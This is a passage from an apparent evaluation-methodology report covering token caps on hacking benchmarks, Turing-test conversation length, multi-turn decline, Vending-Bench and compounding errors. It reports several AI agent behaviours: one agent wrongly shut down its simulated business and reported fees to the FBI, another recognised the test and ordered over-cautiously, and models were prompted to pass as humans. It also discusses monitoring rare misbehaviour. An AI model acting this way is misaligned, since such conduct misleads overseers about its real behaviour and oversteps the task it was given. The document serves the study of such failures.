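The slope of the curve near the cap gives further evidence. McFadyen and colleagues treated a curve as still rising if its final doubling of budget added at least 0.3 points. By that rule, Terminal-Bench scores were still rising for all six models at 10 million tokens, and scores on AISI's shorter hacking tasks were still rising for all ten models at 50 million. On small benchmarks, a single lucky run can meet this threshold. With 12 FrontierMath problems and five runs of each, one success during the final doubling adds 1.7 points.

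A performance curve can flatten because the agent is stuck or because it has nearly finished the task. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off after completing few of the 32 steps, while Mythos Preview levelled off near the top. A limit on turns or minutes can also flatten the curve while the agent still has tokens left, so the evaluator has to check every limit in the software.

The most direct check is to raise the cap and see whether failures become successes, as GPT-5.5's did on the sixth hacking task. But rerunning only the failed tasks makes the higher cap look more helpful than it is, because a task that the agent solves 40% of the time under the old cap has a 40% chance of succeeding on a fresh attempt even if the cap stays the same. The evaluator can avoid this bias by continuing each stopped run from where it left off, or by rerunning the failures under both caps.

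A score at one token budget can be used to compare systems at that budget if they have the same tools and rules for submitting answers. It is also a reasonable minimum for what a system could do with more tokens, provided that someone can recognise a right answer and stop there. It cannot show that a system lacks a dangerous ability unless the budget is at least as large as a determined attacker's would be. AISI's hacking runs cost about $10 each on average with a cap of 50 million tokens, so an attacker would have little reason to stop at 2 million.

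## How long a conversation must be to tell a person from a model

Raising a token cap costs an evaluator money, but lengthening a chat test takes more of the judge's and the human partner's time. Whether the extra time helps the judge depends on the machine. In the study by Jones and Bergen, judges recruited online picked the person over ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot, 73% of the time in five-minute conversations and 83% in fifteen-minute ones. When the machine was a language model instructed to imitate a shy young internet user, judges recruited the same way did no better than chance at either length.

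### Turing's five minutes

The five-minute limit comes from a prediction in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950). Turing believed that in about fifty years, a computer with a storage capacity of about a billion bits would play the imitation game so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it "after five minutes of questioning". The rules of the game, which come earlier in the paper, set no time limit or percentage. They start from a game in which a judge has to tell a woman from a man pretending to be one. Turing asked whether judges would be wrong as often when a machine took the man's place.

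The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats the time, the percentage and the number of exchanges as adjustable. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Turing never said there had to be a limit, so judges could play until they felt confident. But many people have read Turing's forecast as a pass mark. *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel‐paired imitation game* (Shah and Warwick, 2010) refers to "Turing's 30 per cent pass rate". In 2014, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled 33% of judges in a contest and was then reported to have passed the Turing test.

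Turing predicted that by about 2000, judges would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling a machine from a person after five minutes of questioning. This came true about 25 years late, when judges identified GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from 2025, in only 64% of five-minute games, even when it had no instructions about what sort of person to imitate. The 70% figure would be far too lenient as a pass mark, because even ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, came within three percentage points of it in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games with online participants.

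### From two minutes to no limit

In 2023, more than two million people played "Human or Not?", an online game from AI21 Labs. Each player chatted with one partner for two minutes and then guessed whether it was a person or a bot. In the first two million conversations, players were right 60% of the time about bots and 73% of the time about people. Those rates imply a d′ of about 0.87, which would give 73% accuracy in a test where each player chats with both a person and a bot and then says which is which. Many players pretended to be bots to see how their partners would react, which caused some of the confusion.

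Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, compared a two-minute test with a five-minute one. They told a small Llama model to write like a person, with typos and hesitation. Participants identified it 44% of the time in the short test and 71% in the long one. In the long test, the researchers also let participants compare the model with a real person, checked that participants understood the instructions and paid a bonus for a right answer. In the short test, the partner was always the AI, so answering "AI" was always correct. Because the two percentages measure different things, the gap between them is poor evidence of how conversation length affects detection.

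In *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026, first posted in 2025), judges could take as long as they liked. They correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long since surpassed, in 36 of 37 games, and the median game lasted 12 minutes. The model failed badly by Turing's own standard, which compares this result with a game in which judges try to tell a man from a woman. In that game, judges took a median of 24 minutes and were right in only 16 of 37 games.

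Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain why models passed in other studies. The square-root rule gives this some support. Jones and Bergen's judges identified GPT-4o, a similar model, in 78% of five-minute games, and under the rule that would rise to about 89% at twelve minutes. The 95% confidence interval for 36 out of 37 starts at about 86%, so extra time could account for most of the difference.

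The prompt could also explain the result. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to answer in formal language, which many people associate with machines. Four of their 74 games ended within five minutes, and the judge was right in all four. Across both kinds of game, duration did not predict accuracy. But judges decided when to stop, so harder cases may have lasted longer, which would hide any benefit of a longer conversation.

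### Five minutes against fifteen

Jones and Bergen avoided part of this problem by setting the length themselves. They ran 1,023 five-minute games with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. The judge saw the conversations with both partners side by side. Messages were limited to 300 characters, and nobody could send two in a row.

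Every language model received a prompt explaining the game and summarising recent news. Some also received a persona prompt describing an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, leaves out full stops and mostly replies in fewer than five words. In a later study, 205 new Prolific participants played 396 games of fifteen minutes each. The table gives the share of games in which the judge mistook the machine for the person.

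| Machine | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69.2% | 75.5% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59.3% |
| LLaMA 3.1 with persona | 45.4% | 64.7% | 55.6% |
| LLaMA 3.1 without persona | 26.4% | 47.1% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 27.7% | 42.1% | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 16.7% | 25.4% | – |
| ELIZA | 18.3% | 27.4% | 16.8% |

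Across both groups in the five-minute games, the persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's rate from 36% to 73% and LLaMA's from 38% to 56%. Both increases are larger than any change in the table between five and fifteen minutes. The largest apparent drop, from 75.5% to 59.3%, is between two different models, because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by the time of the fifteen-minute study.

Only ELIZA and LLaMA with the persona prompt played at both lengths. The comparisons below are calculated from Jones and Bergen's published counts. LLaMA's rate fell by 9 points and ELIZA's by almost 11. Each fall is about 1.6 standard errors, which is too small to be statistically significant. Detecting a fall the size of LLaMA's with 80% power would take about 450 games at each length, roughly three times as many as Jones and Bergen ran.

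Both rates fell, though, and together the drops amount to about 2.3 standard errors, which makes luck a less likely explanation. This does not prove that the extra time was the cause, because the longer games also had different participants, who judged two games each instead of four and could not end a game early.

The square-root rule fits ELIZA well. Prolific judges were right 72.6% of the time in five-minute games, where the median conversation had 8 messages. In fifteen-minute games the median was 22 messages, so the rule predicts 84% accuracy, and the observed figure was 83%. The close match is partly luck, because the prediction is based on only 73 five-minute games and could reasonably lie anywhere from 70% to 94%.

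The rule does not hold for LLaMA. Judges were right in 35% of the five-minute games, well below chance. If longer conversations had provided more of the same evidence, accuracy should have fallen to about 27%, but it rose to 44%. The gap between the predicted and observed accuracy is about 2.3 standard errors, allowing for the uncertainty in both.

Jones and Bergen also looked for an effect of duration within each study. Judges could end the five-minute games early, and overall their accuracy was not significantly related to how long a game lasted. In longer games, judges were more accurate against LLaMA and less accurate against ELIZA, but both results are borderline given that several models were tested. The ELIZA result is probably a selection effect, since a judge who spots ELIZA at once has no reason to continue. When Jones and Bergen fixed the length at fifteen minutes, judges did better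 against ELIZA. Within those games, the number of messages had no detectable effect on accuracy. *Human or Machine?* (2026), a Turing test with spoken conversations, also found no significant trend with length.

### When more evidence makes a judge more wrong

Judges comparing a person with GPT-4.5 under the persona prompt were right 27% of the time. They were picking up a real difference between the two but drawing the wrong conclusion from it, since someone who reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time.

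If a judge knows how often people and machines produce each clue, the evidence will favor the right answer on average, though the judge can still be unlucky. This is not guaranteed if the judge has the probabilities wrong. Suppose that 40% of real people's messages contain slang, while the persona prompt makes a model use it in 80%. A judge who swaps these figures will count each message with slang as 3.0 decibans of evidence for a person, and each message without it as 4.8 decibans against.

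The model then gains an average of 1.5 decibans per message, and the real person loses 1.7. A judge who starts from even odds becomes more confident in the wrong answer as the conversation gets longer, putting the odds that the model is human at about 4 to 1 after four typical replies and 40 to 1 after eleven.

The accuracy of LLaMA's judges moved the other way, towards chance, rising from 35% at five minutes to 44% at fifteen. One possible reason is that later slang only repeats the same misleading clue, while later answers may contain new and more reliable ones. The change in participants could also explain the rise. The judges were right more often, but their verdicts contained less information, since reversing them would have given 65% accuracy at five minutes and only 56% at fifteen.

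Researchers disagree about what results below chance mean. Rahimov and colleagues argue that a machine should never beat people at seeming human, so accuracy below 50% is a sign of a badly run experiment. Jones and Bergen reply in effect that the test measures how well a partner fits the judge's idea of a person, and a model can fit that idea better than many real people. They also suggest that the human partners might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old.

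The second view explains more of the data, because the bias depended so strongly on the persona prompt. It also suggests a remedy other than longer conversations. Judges in the five-minute study did not learn after each game whether they had been right, so they could not discover that slang was misleading them. Jones and Bergen propose letting judges practise with feedback, which could teach them whether a clue points to a person or a model when another hour of chat might not.

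### Better questions and better-placed judges

By the square-root rule, three questions that each have a d′ of 0.4 provide as much evidence as twelve that each have a d′ of 0.2. A judge who asks better questions can therefore finish much sooner.

Most judges did not ask questions that separate people from models well. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, judges made small talk in 61% of conversations and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Questions about the weather or human experiences worked worst, perhaps because models' training data contains so many descriptions of both.

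Judges were most often right when they typed something bizarre or tried a jailbreak, a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions. Few judges tried either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. An evaluator would have to assign strategies to judges at random to find out whether the strategies themselves help.

Players of "Human or Not?" found similar tricks. Some wrote words backwards, because language models process text in chunks and can have trouble with individual letters. Such tricks may soon stop working as models improve. Players also took typos and slang as signs of a person, although AI21 Labs had built most of its bots to produce both.

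A shared background seems to have helped more than extra time. Against LLaMA with the persona prompt, students were right in 55% of five-minute games and Prolific participants in 35%. That 19-point gap is about three standard errors and twice the gain that came with the longer games. Against ELIZA, students did about as well in five minutes (82%) as Prolific participants in fifteen (83%).

Local knowledge, such as campus lunch spots or the latest slang, may explain some of the students' advantage, but probably not all of it, because they did better with almost every kind of question. Age could matter too. The students averaged 21 and the first Prolific group 39, so a model posing as a 19-year-old would have stood out less from a student partner. Slang would then have helped the students less as a clue, and also misled them less. Even so, students took GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt for a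 fellow student 69% of the time.

Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently predicted accuracy in Jones and Bergen's studies. But participants reported both themselves, and knowing how a model works is different from having practised identifying one. None of these studies tested trained interrogators. Temtsin and colleagues excluded people from computer science and philosophy, following Turing's 1952 remark that judges should not be experts on machines.

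### Judges who only read the conversation

People often come across a suspected bot in someone else's conversation, where they cannot question it. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (*GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, 2024) gave 109 students 500 transcripts from an earlier Turing test. The students were right 48.6% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the judges who had held the conversations. The two groups came from different populations, which may account for part of the gap. The students were still good at spotting ELIZA and had the most trouble with the GPT-based models.

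The readers did worse on longer transcripts. Rathi and colleagues suspect that both this and the odd ELIZA result arose because the original judges could stop once they felt sure. An obvious giveaway would have led a judge to stop early, so longer transcripts were less likely to contain one.

*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. The systems had to pick the human partner in each pair. The original judges had been right in 55% of these games. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns in text, was right in 89%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in 78%.

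Five minutes of chat contained far more evidence than people used. On the pairs without a persona prompt, the human judges were right 69% of the time and Opus 4.6 was right 96% of the time. By the square-root rule, people would have needed conversations about thirteen times as long, or a little over an hour, to match Opus 4.6. Even that estimate assumes they would keep finding new evidence at the same rate.

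The persona prompt lowered human accuracy to 40% and Opus 4.6's accuracy to 59%. GPTZero's results hardly changed, which suggests that the prompt affected the impression the models made more than it affected the statistical patterns in their text. However, GPTZero was right about ELIZA only 59% of the time, probably because ELIZA's canned replies look nothing like a language model's output. Opus 4.6 identified ELIZA every time.

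Extra text did not reliably help these systems. Opus 4.6's accuracy ranged from 59% to 86% and did not rise steadily with conversation length. GPTZero did slightly worse when it read the whole conversation (86%) than when it read only the hidden partner's messages (89%). A human judge always wrote the other half, so it added words but little evidence about the partner. Some of the machines' advantage may be temporary, because the best AI judges came out after the models they were judging and may have been trained on text from those models.

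### What an hour would add

The hour-long tests that Jones and Bergen suggest would show whether a model could keep up a long deception, such as a fraud that depends on slowly gaining someone's trust. The existing results are too imprecise to predict the outcome. If judges' accuracy against LLaMA kept improving at the rate seen between five and fifteen minutes, it would reach about 82% after an hour, but the uncertainty in the two measurements makes anything from 30% to 99% plausible. For ELIZA, the square-root rule gives 98%.

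An hour-long conversation might also expose differences that do not exist in the first few minutes. Wu, Wu and Zhao (2024), in *X-Turing*, tried to test this without requiring people to chat for hours. They gave a model samples of a real person's chat messages and told it to imitate that person. For the longest test, the model first wrote a hundred turns of imaginary conversation and then chatted with a real partner for ten more. Volunteers compared those last ten turns with a conversation between two people.

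| Length of conversation | Judges took GPT-4 for the person |
|---|---|
| 3 turns | 51.9% |
| 10 turns | 38.9% |
| 110 turns, of which judges read the last 10 | 13.3% |

Judges read more text in the ten-turn test than in the three-turn test, so the drop between them could come from the extra evidence. In the 110-turn test they again read only ten turns, so the further drop must come from a change in how the model wrote. Its messages had become wordier compared with those of the person it was imitating. In terms of the square-root rule, the longer history raised d′ and left n the same.

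A real conversation of 110 turns might not have this effect. The model wrote both sides of the first hundred turns, so its habits could build up without a person interrupting them. The models are also old, which makes the experiment a poor basis for predicting what current models would do in long tests with people. It is still a good reason to run those tests.

A human judge with an hour could also return to earlier answers. If someone claims in the third minute to have grown up in San Diego, the judge can casually ask about it in the fiftieth. A contradiction would be much more telling than another typo. A five-minute game leaves little time for this. But the judge would have to plan such questions, and most of the judges in these studies preferred small talk.

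Temtsin and colleagues recommend allowing about 44 minutes per game, which would have been long enough for 97% of their man-and-woman games. They intend this as a guide for booking participants and advise against cutting judges off. But when judges choose the length, a difficult partner can make a game longer, so the evaluator cannot tell whether the extra time made the judge more accurate.

One solution is to run every game for an hour and ask for a provisional verdict after 5, 15 and 30 minutes. The evaluator could then compare the same judges and partners at each length. Some judges might stubbornly stick to an early answer, so a randomly chosen group should give only a final verdict. About 200 games would give an 80% chance of detecting that judges are right 60% of the time rather than 50%. Paying two people per game the $16.50 an hour that Prolific participants earned in the five-minute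 study would cost about $6,600.

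## How to measure whether performance falls as an interaction grows

A language model that can solve a problem set out in one message often fails when the user reveals the same problem over several messages. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two situations in more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models and found that scores fell by an average of 39% when the problem was spread over several messages. A long interaction differs from a short one in several ways at once, so this drop alone does not show that models get worse as conversations get longer. An evaluator needs a separate control for each difference.

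| What may lower the score | Control | Sign that this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| There is more text to read | Ask the same question after a short history and after a long one, both free of errors | Accuracy is lower after the long history |
| Information arrives in pieces | Give all the pieces in one message | The score recovers |
| The system has already made mistakes | Edit the history to contain more or fewer errors, without changing its length | Accuracy falls as the errors increase |
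| There are more steps at which to fail | Score every step separately | Accuracy per step stays level, but fewer runs finish without an error |

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, warns that researchers often confuse the number of steps in a task with the amount of text a model can read at once. The two can differ because software can take an agent through thousands of steps while showing it only a short summary of what came before.

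### Instructions in pieces

Laban and colleagues collected 90 to 120 instructions for each of six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and school maths, and split each instruction into pieces. In one maths problem, a man buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150%, and the model has to work out his profit. In the split version, the user starts by asking about the profit and gives the three figures in later messages. A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The tested model could answer at any point, and only its best answer counted.

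When the models received all the pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95% of their original score. Most of the drop therefore came from spreading the pieces over several messages, not from the rewording.

The amount of text probably didn't cause the decline, since most of the conversations fitted within 8,000 tokens and none needed more than 20,000. The number of messages also mattered less than whether there was more than one. Laban and colleagues took 31 instructions and made versions of each that were split across one to eight messages. In its poorer runs (the 10th percentile), OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 81 with one message, 38 with two and 19 with eight, so the second message accounted for more than two thirds of the drop. These instructions were unusually complex, because each had to contain eight separable pieces, and simpler ones might show a more gradual decline. But on this evidence,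 the study measures the effect of incomplete instructions more than that of length.

Models tended to answer too early, guessing at the missing information, and then relied on that first answer even when later messages contradicted it. Repeating all the earlier pieces in each new message improved scores by 15% to 20%, but they were still lower than when models received everything in a single message.

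Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and divided the drop in performance into lost aptitude and lost reliability. They defined aptitude as a model's 90th-percentile score on an instruction, and unreliability as the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles. (Classical test theory uses "reliability" in a different sense.) Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by an average of 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. GPT-4.1's scores fell from 82 to 71 in good runs and from 68 to 24 in poor ones.

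The labels "aptitude" and "unreliability" can mislead, because answers to four of the six kinds of task are either right or wrong. Suppose a model gets a question right in all ten runs when it comes in one message, but in only six of ten when it comes in pieces. The model's average falls by 40 points, but its aptitude stays at 100 because its good runs still succeed, and its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. An ordinary fall in the chance of success is therefore counted entirely as a loss of reliability.

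The division is still useful because it shows that many of the extra failures are on questions the model can get right on another attempt. Laban and colleagues advise users who are not making progress to ask the model to gather all their requirements into one instruction, which they can then paste into a new conversation.

The drop could be smaller or larger with real users than with simulated ones. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) notes that the simulated user never corrected a model's wrong assumptions, whereas a real person might. Rewriting the user's messages to make the intention explicit recovered much of the lost performance. Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse than simulated ones, because real users misunderstand terms, give up or want impossible things. Both effects are plausible, and only an experiment with real users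 could show which is larger.

### Requests that change along the way

The models in that study all date from 2025 or earlier. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, tested newer models and added two complications. The simulated user could revise a detail, such as changing a restaurant's location from New York to Brooklyn, or switch to a related task, such as booking a table after finding the restaurant. Every conversation ended with a question from an existing benchmark, so the researchers could check the final answer automatically. The table gives the percentage of tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed.

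| Conversation | School maths | Database queries | Web research | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 99 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Two details revealed later | 96 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Two details revised | 97 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Two switches of task | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| Two of each | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

GPT-5.5 scored only three points lower in maths when it received details late. In the earlier study, which drew its maths problems from the same benchmark, GPT-4.1's score fell from 92% to 71%. The comparison is rough, because Tack and colleagues held back fewer details, but newer models seem to handle this kind of conversation better.

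The three middle rows of the table all have three user messages, so the number of messages cannot explain why switching tasks hurt performance so much more in maths and database queries. Models often lost track of what the user now wanted. When Tack and colleagues asked the slightly older GPT-5.1 to state the user's current request, it was right 98% of the time after two late details but only 82% of the time after two switches. Restating the full request at every turn raised GPT-5.5's score on database queries with switches from 65% to 75%. This recovered only two thirds of the loss, so a model can also answer badly when it has been told exactly what the user wants.

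The web research results are harder to interpret. Late details alone lowered the score to 46%, but adding revisions and switches raised it to 57%. With 100 questions per condition, some of this variation is probably chance.

Three models, including GPT-5.1, scored zero on software repair in the longest conversations. Tack and colleagues attribute such drops mainly to agents reaching their limit of 100 tool calls per turn. They gave two other models 200 calls, and one of them, DeepSeek V3.2, scored 76% in both the single-message and seven-message versions. The zeros therefore reflect the cap more than the length of the conversation.

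### More text and earlier mistakes

To separate the effect of long text from the effect of earlier mistakes, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. Each turn names one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when answering without reasoning first, even Qwen3-32B, the best of a group of small and medium-sized models, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

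Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the models' earlier answers. With every past answer corrected, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, which suggests that the longer text itself reduced accuracy somewhat. Part of this fall may be because the first turn is easier, since the total starts at zero and the model has to look up a number but do no real addition. Much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when their past answers were all correct.

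Putting mistakes into the history lowered accuracy at turn 100, and more mistakes lowered it further. This comparison is cleaner because only the errors change, while the turn and the amount of text stay the same. Larger models were no less affected. Sinha and colleagues suggest that language models tend to continue whatever pattern is in their context, even a pattern of wrong answers.

Reasoning before each answer removed the effect of earlier errors. Qwen3 models trained to reason were about equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. The models did not refer to those answers in their written reasoning, which may be why the errors did not lower their accuracy.

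This protection may not extend to open-ended work. In Laban and colleagues' conversations, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the other models. An early mistake was usually a wrong guess about what the user wanted, and the models built later answers on it.

Some fixes for long conversations change several things at once. In *MT-OSC*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) used software to condense the chat history in the background, which cut the text by up to 72% in ten-turn conversations. Across 13 models, this narrowed the performance gap between instructions split over several turns and instructions given all at once. But condensing both shortens the text and gathers scattered details into one place, so the result does not show which change helped.

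An evaluator can separate the effect of splitting a request from the effect of long text with four versions of the same test. The request comes either complete or in pieces, with or without a long stretch of irrelevant text. If the extra text lowers the score by 5 points on both complete and split requests, the two effects add up. If it lowers the score by 5 points on complete requests and 20 on split ones, long text makes it harder for the model to put the pieces together.

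### A simulated year in business

Most real agents face all of these difficulties together. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had agents run a simulated vending machine business, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. Each job, such as ordering stock or setting a price, was easy, but a run could last 2,000 messages and use about 25 million tokens. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. Its five runs varied widely, and in the worst it sold nothing.

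Breakdowns usually began with a small misunderstanding. For example, an agent read that a delivery was due on a certain day, tried to stock the machine that morning and found that the goods had not arrived. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed instead of waiting a few hours as a person would have, and then reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a financial crime.

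Backlund and Petersson examined whether these failures began when the agent's memory filled up. Each agent saw only the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history, so once the history reached that length, the oldest parts dropped out and the input stopped growing. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167, and they concluded that growing input alone could not explain the breakdowns.

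The correlation is weak support for this conclusion because it depends on a single model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling 86 days before its memory was full. Among the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81. The timing is better evidence, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled, and o3-mini for 34, so the amount of text had been constant for weeks when they failed. Three other models stopped within a week of their memory filling, and they may have failed because early information had dropped out of memory.

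The amount of text could still matter in other ways. When Backlund and Petersson varied the memory of GPT-4o mini, the agents with larger memories did worse. But they tested each setting only five times, on a model that is now very old.

The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year and 3,000 to 6,000 messages. It includes dishonest suppliers and late deliveries, and scores models by their final bank balance. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7, $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $5,422 for Claude Fable 5.1.

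These differences no longer have much to do with agents' performance declining during the run. In the original test, every leading model used its tools much less after about 120 days. The best models now keep up a steady rate of activity all year, with no sign of decline, and Andon Labs attributes their success partly to finding good prices. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, four times what GPT-6 Astra made. An agent that overpays for soft drinks every week will finish far below that figure even if its performance stays constant.

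A model's excessive suspicion can also lower its score. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on a post by Andon Labs, Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth. It recognised the test, treated a supplier's closure as a set-up and placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices.

Comparing agents with a simple program helps show how much of a low score comes from poor decisions. In *AutoVend* (2026), each agent managed 20 machines that shared a warehouse, and four of the five agents did worse than a fixed set of restocking rules.

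To measure decline within a run, an evaluator could pause the simulation on day 200 and give a fresh copy of the agent the same stock, cash and notes, but not the long message history. If the copy earned more than the original over the next month, something in the history was reducing the original's earnings. Comparing the original's profits in March and September would not show this, because demand changes with the seasons and the business has more money to spend later in the year. This control is possible in a simulation but not in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where agents run real businesses and nobody can replay the same month with a different agent.

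### How small error rates compound

A long task can be harder to finish even if nothing about the agent changes. If the agent gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent, it completes n steps without a mistake with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time, and at 99.5%, 61% of the time.

Sinha and colleagues calculate the number of steps that an agent completes without error half the time as ln 0.5 / ln p, where p is its accuracy on each step. This gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 138 at 99.5%, so halving the error rate doubles the number of steps. An improvement of half a percentage point therefore looks trivial on a test of single steps but large on a test of long tasks.

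The next table shows whether long tasks can tell two systems apart with less testing. It uses the formula applied earlier to compare 70% with 75%, with the same 5% false-positive rate and 80% power. A run succeeds only if it contains no errors.

| Steps per run | Success at 99% per step | Success at 99.5% per step | Runs per system | Total steps per system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.5% | 4,700 | 4,700 |
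| 10 | 90% | 95% | 480 | 4,800 |
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 64 | 6,400 |
| 200 | 13% | 37% | 50 | 10,000 |
| 400 | 2% | 13% | 77 | 31,000 |

The 64 long runs contain 6,400 steps in total, more than the 4,700 single steps. They are less efficient because a run counts as one failure whether it contains one error or five, which discards information about the error rate. With runs of 400 steps, nearly every run fails, so much more information is lost. An evaluator who can score each step therefore saves nothing by joining independent steps into long runs.

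Long runs are worthwhile when only the final outcome can be scored. In another of Sinha and colleagues' experiments, models received many words at once and had to return a single total, working through the additions in their own reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 2,176 additions before its accuracy fell below 80%, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432. If errors are independent and the models never correct them, these figures imply one error in about 9,800 additions for GPT-5 and one in about 1,900 for Sonnet 4. At those rates, both models would score above 99% on a test with ten additions.

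Long runs are also useful when errors affect one another. Suppose two agents each make an error on 1% of steps, but the second agent's rate rises to 10% after its first error. No number of isolated steps could distinguish them. Over 100 connected steps, the first agent makes one error on average and the second makes 4.3. The evaluator has to count the errors to see the difference, because both agents finish without any errors 37% of the time.

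Outcome-only tests of long tasks are expensive. A year of *Vending-Bench 2* costs about $810 in fees for GPT-6 Astra, so 64 runs would cost about $52,000. Andon Labs averaged six runs per model in September.

### Whether the chance of failure stays constant

The compounding formula assumes a constant hazard, which is the chance that a run fails at the next step given that it has not failed yet. If the hazard is constant, the success rate at 200 steps should be the square of the success rate at 100. For example, an agent that completes 60% of 100-step runs should complete 36% of 200-step runs. A lower figure means the hazard rises as the run goes on, and a higher one suggests it falls.

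The results of Sinha and colleagues' adding task do not fit a constant hazard from the first turn. At 99% accuracy per turn, half of the runs would have reached turn 69 without an error, but half of Qwen3-32B's runs had an error before turn 15. The model's own mistakes cannot explain this, since a run contains no mistakes until the first one. Longer text may have contributed, but an easy first turn followed by a higher and fairly level hazard may be enough of an explanation. To test whether longer text contributed, an evaluator could leave out the first turn and compare the error rate in, for example, turns 2 to 6 with that in turns 10 to 14, using only the runs that were still free of errors.

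A hazard can also appear to fall when the agent isn't improving as it works. Suppose half the tasks in a test have an error rate of 0.5% per step and half have 2%. Average success is 37% at 100 steps. With a constant hazard it would be 14% at 200 steps, but it is actually 19%, because most of the runs that survive the first 100 steps are on the easier tasks. This may be one reason why success falls more slowly on very long tasks than compounding predicts. For an agent with an eight-hour time horizon, a constant hazard gives 6% success on 32-hour tasks, compared with 20% on the simple curve described earlier. Running the same task repeatedly avoids mixing easy and hard tasks.

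Recovery from errors causes a bigger departure from the formula. If an agent slips on 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten slips, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and it completes 100 steps successfully 90% of the time instead of the 37% the formula predicts. The size of this effect depends on the task. Tests can reveal a programming bug soon after it appears, while an agent that has misread a customer's request may get no sign of the mistake until the end.

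Sinha and colleagues found that prompting models to verify their own answers did not fully stop earlier errors from causing later ones. Removing the earlier history from the models' context worked better.

The original *Vending-Bench* includes both a run that never recovered from a failure and one that did. In the first, o3-mini began describing its actions in ordinary sentences instead of calling its tools, and it didn't recover in the remaining 1,300 or so messages. In the second, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared at message 245 that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it inferred from the date on an old email that its goods had arrived, and it started selling again. A test capped at 1,000 messages would have recorded both runs as permanent failures.

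## How long to watch for rare or slowly developing misbehaviour

Agents fail at long tasks often enough for an evaluator to count the failures. But misbehaviour, such as lying to a user or using a forbidden password, may be so rare that several hundred runs contain no cases. The evaluator then has to work out which rates of misbehaviour a clean result rules out.

If a system misbehaves in a share p of runs, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean runs, an evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean runs, and at that rate a chatbot with a million conversations a day would still misbehave in 100 conversations a day.

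The 3/n limit assumes that the runs are independent and that the monitor misses nothing. If the 300 runs are ten attempts at each of 30 scenarios, and the scenario largely determines what the system does, they provide little more information than 30 independent runs, and the limit is about 10%. If the monitor catches only half of the cases, the limit doubles to 6/n. The limit also applies only to runs of the same length as those tested.

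### Constant and rising hazards

What we can learn about long runs from short ones depends on the hazard, which here means the chance that misbehaviour begins at the next turn. For four invented systems, the table gives the chance of at least one incident in a run.

| Hazard per turn | 10 turns | 100 turns | 1,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 at the first turn, then zero | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
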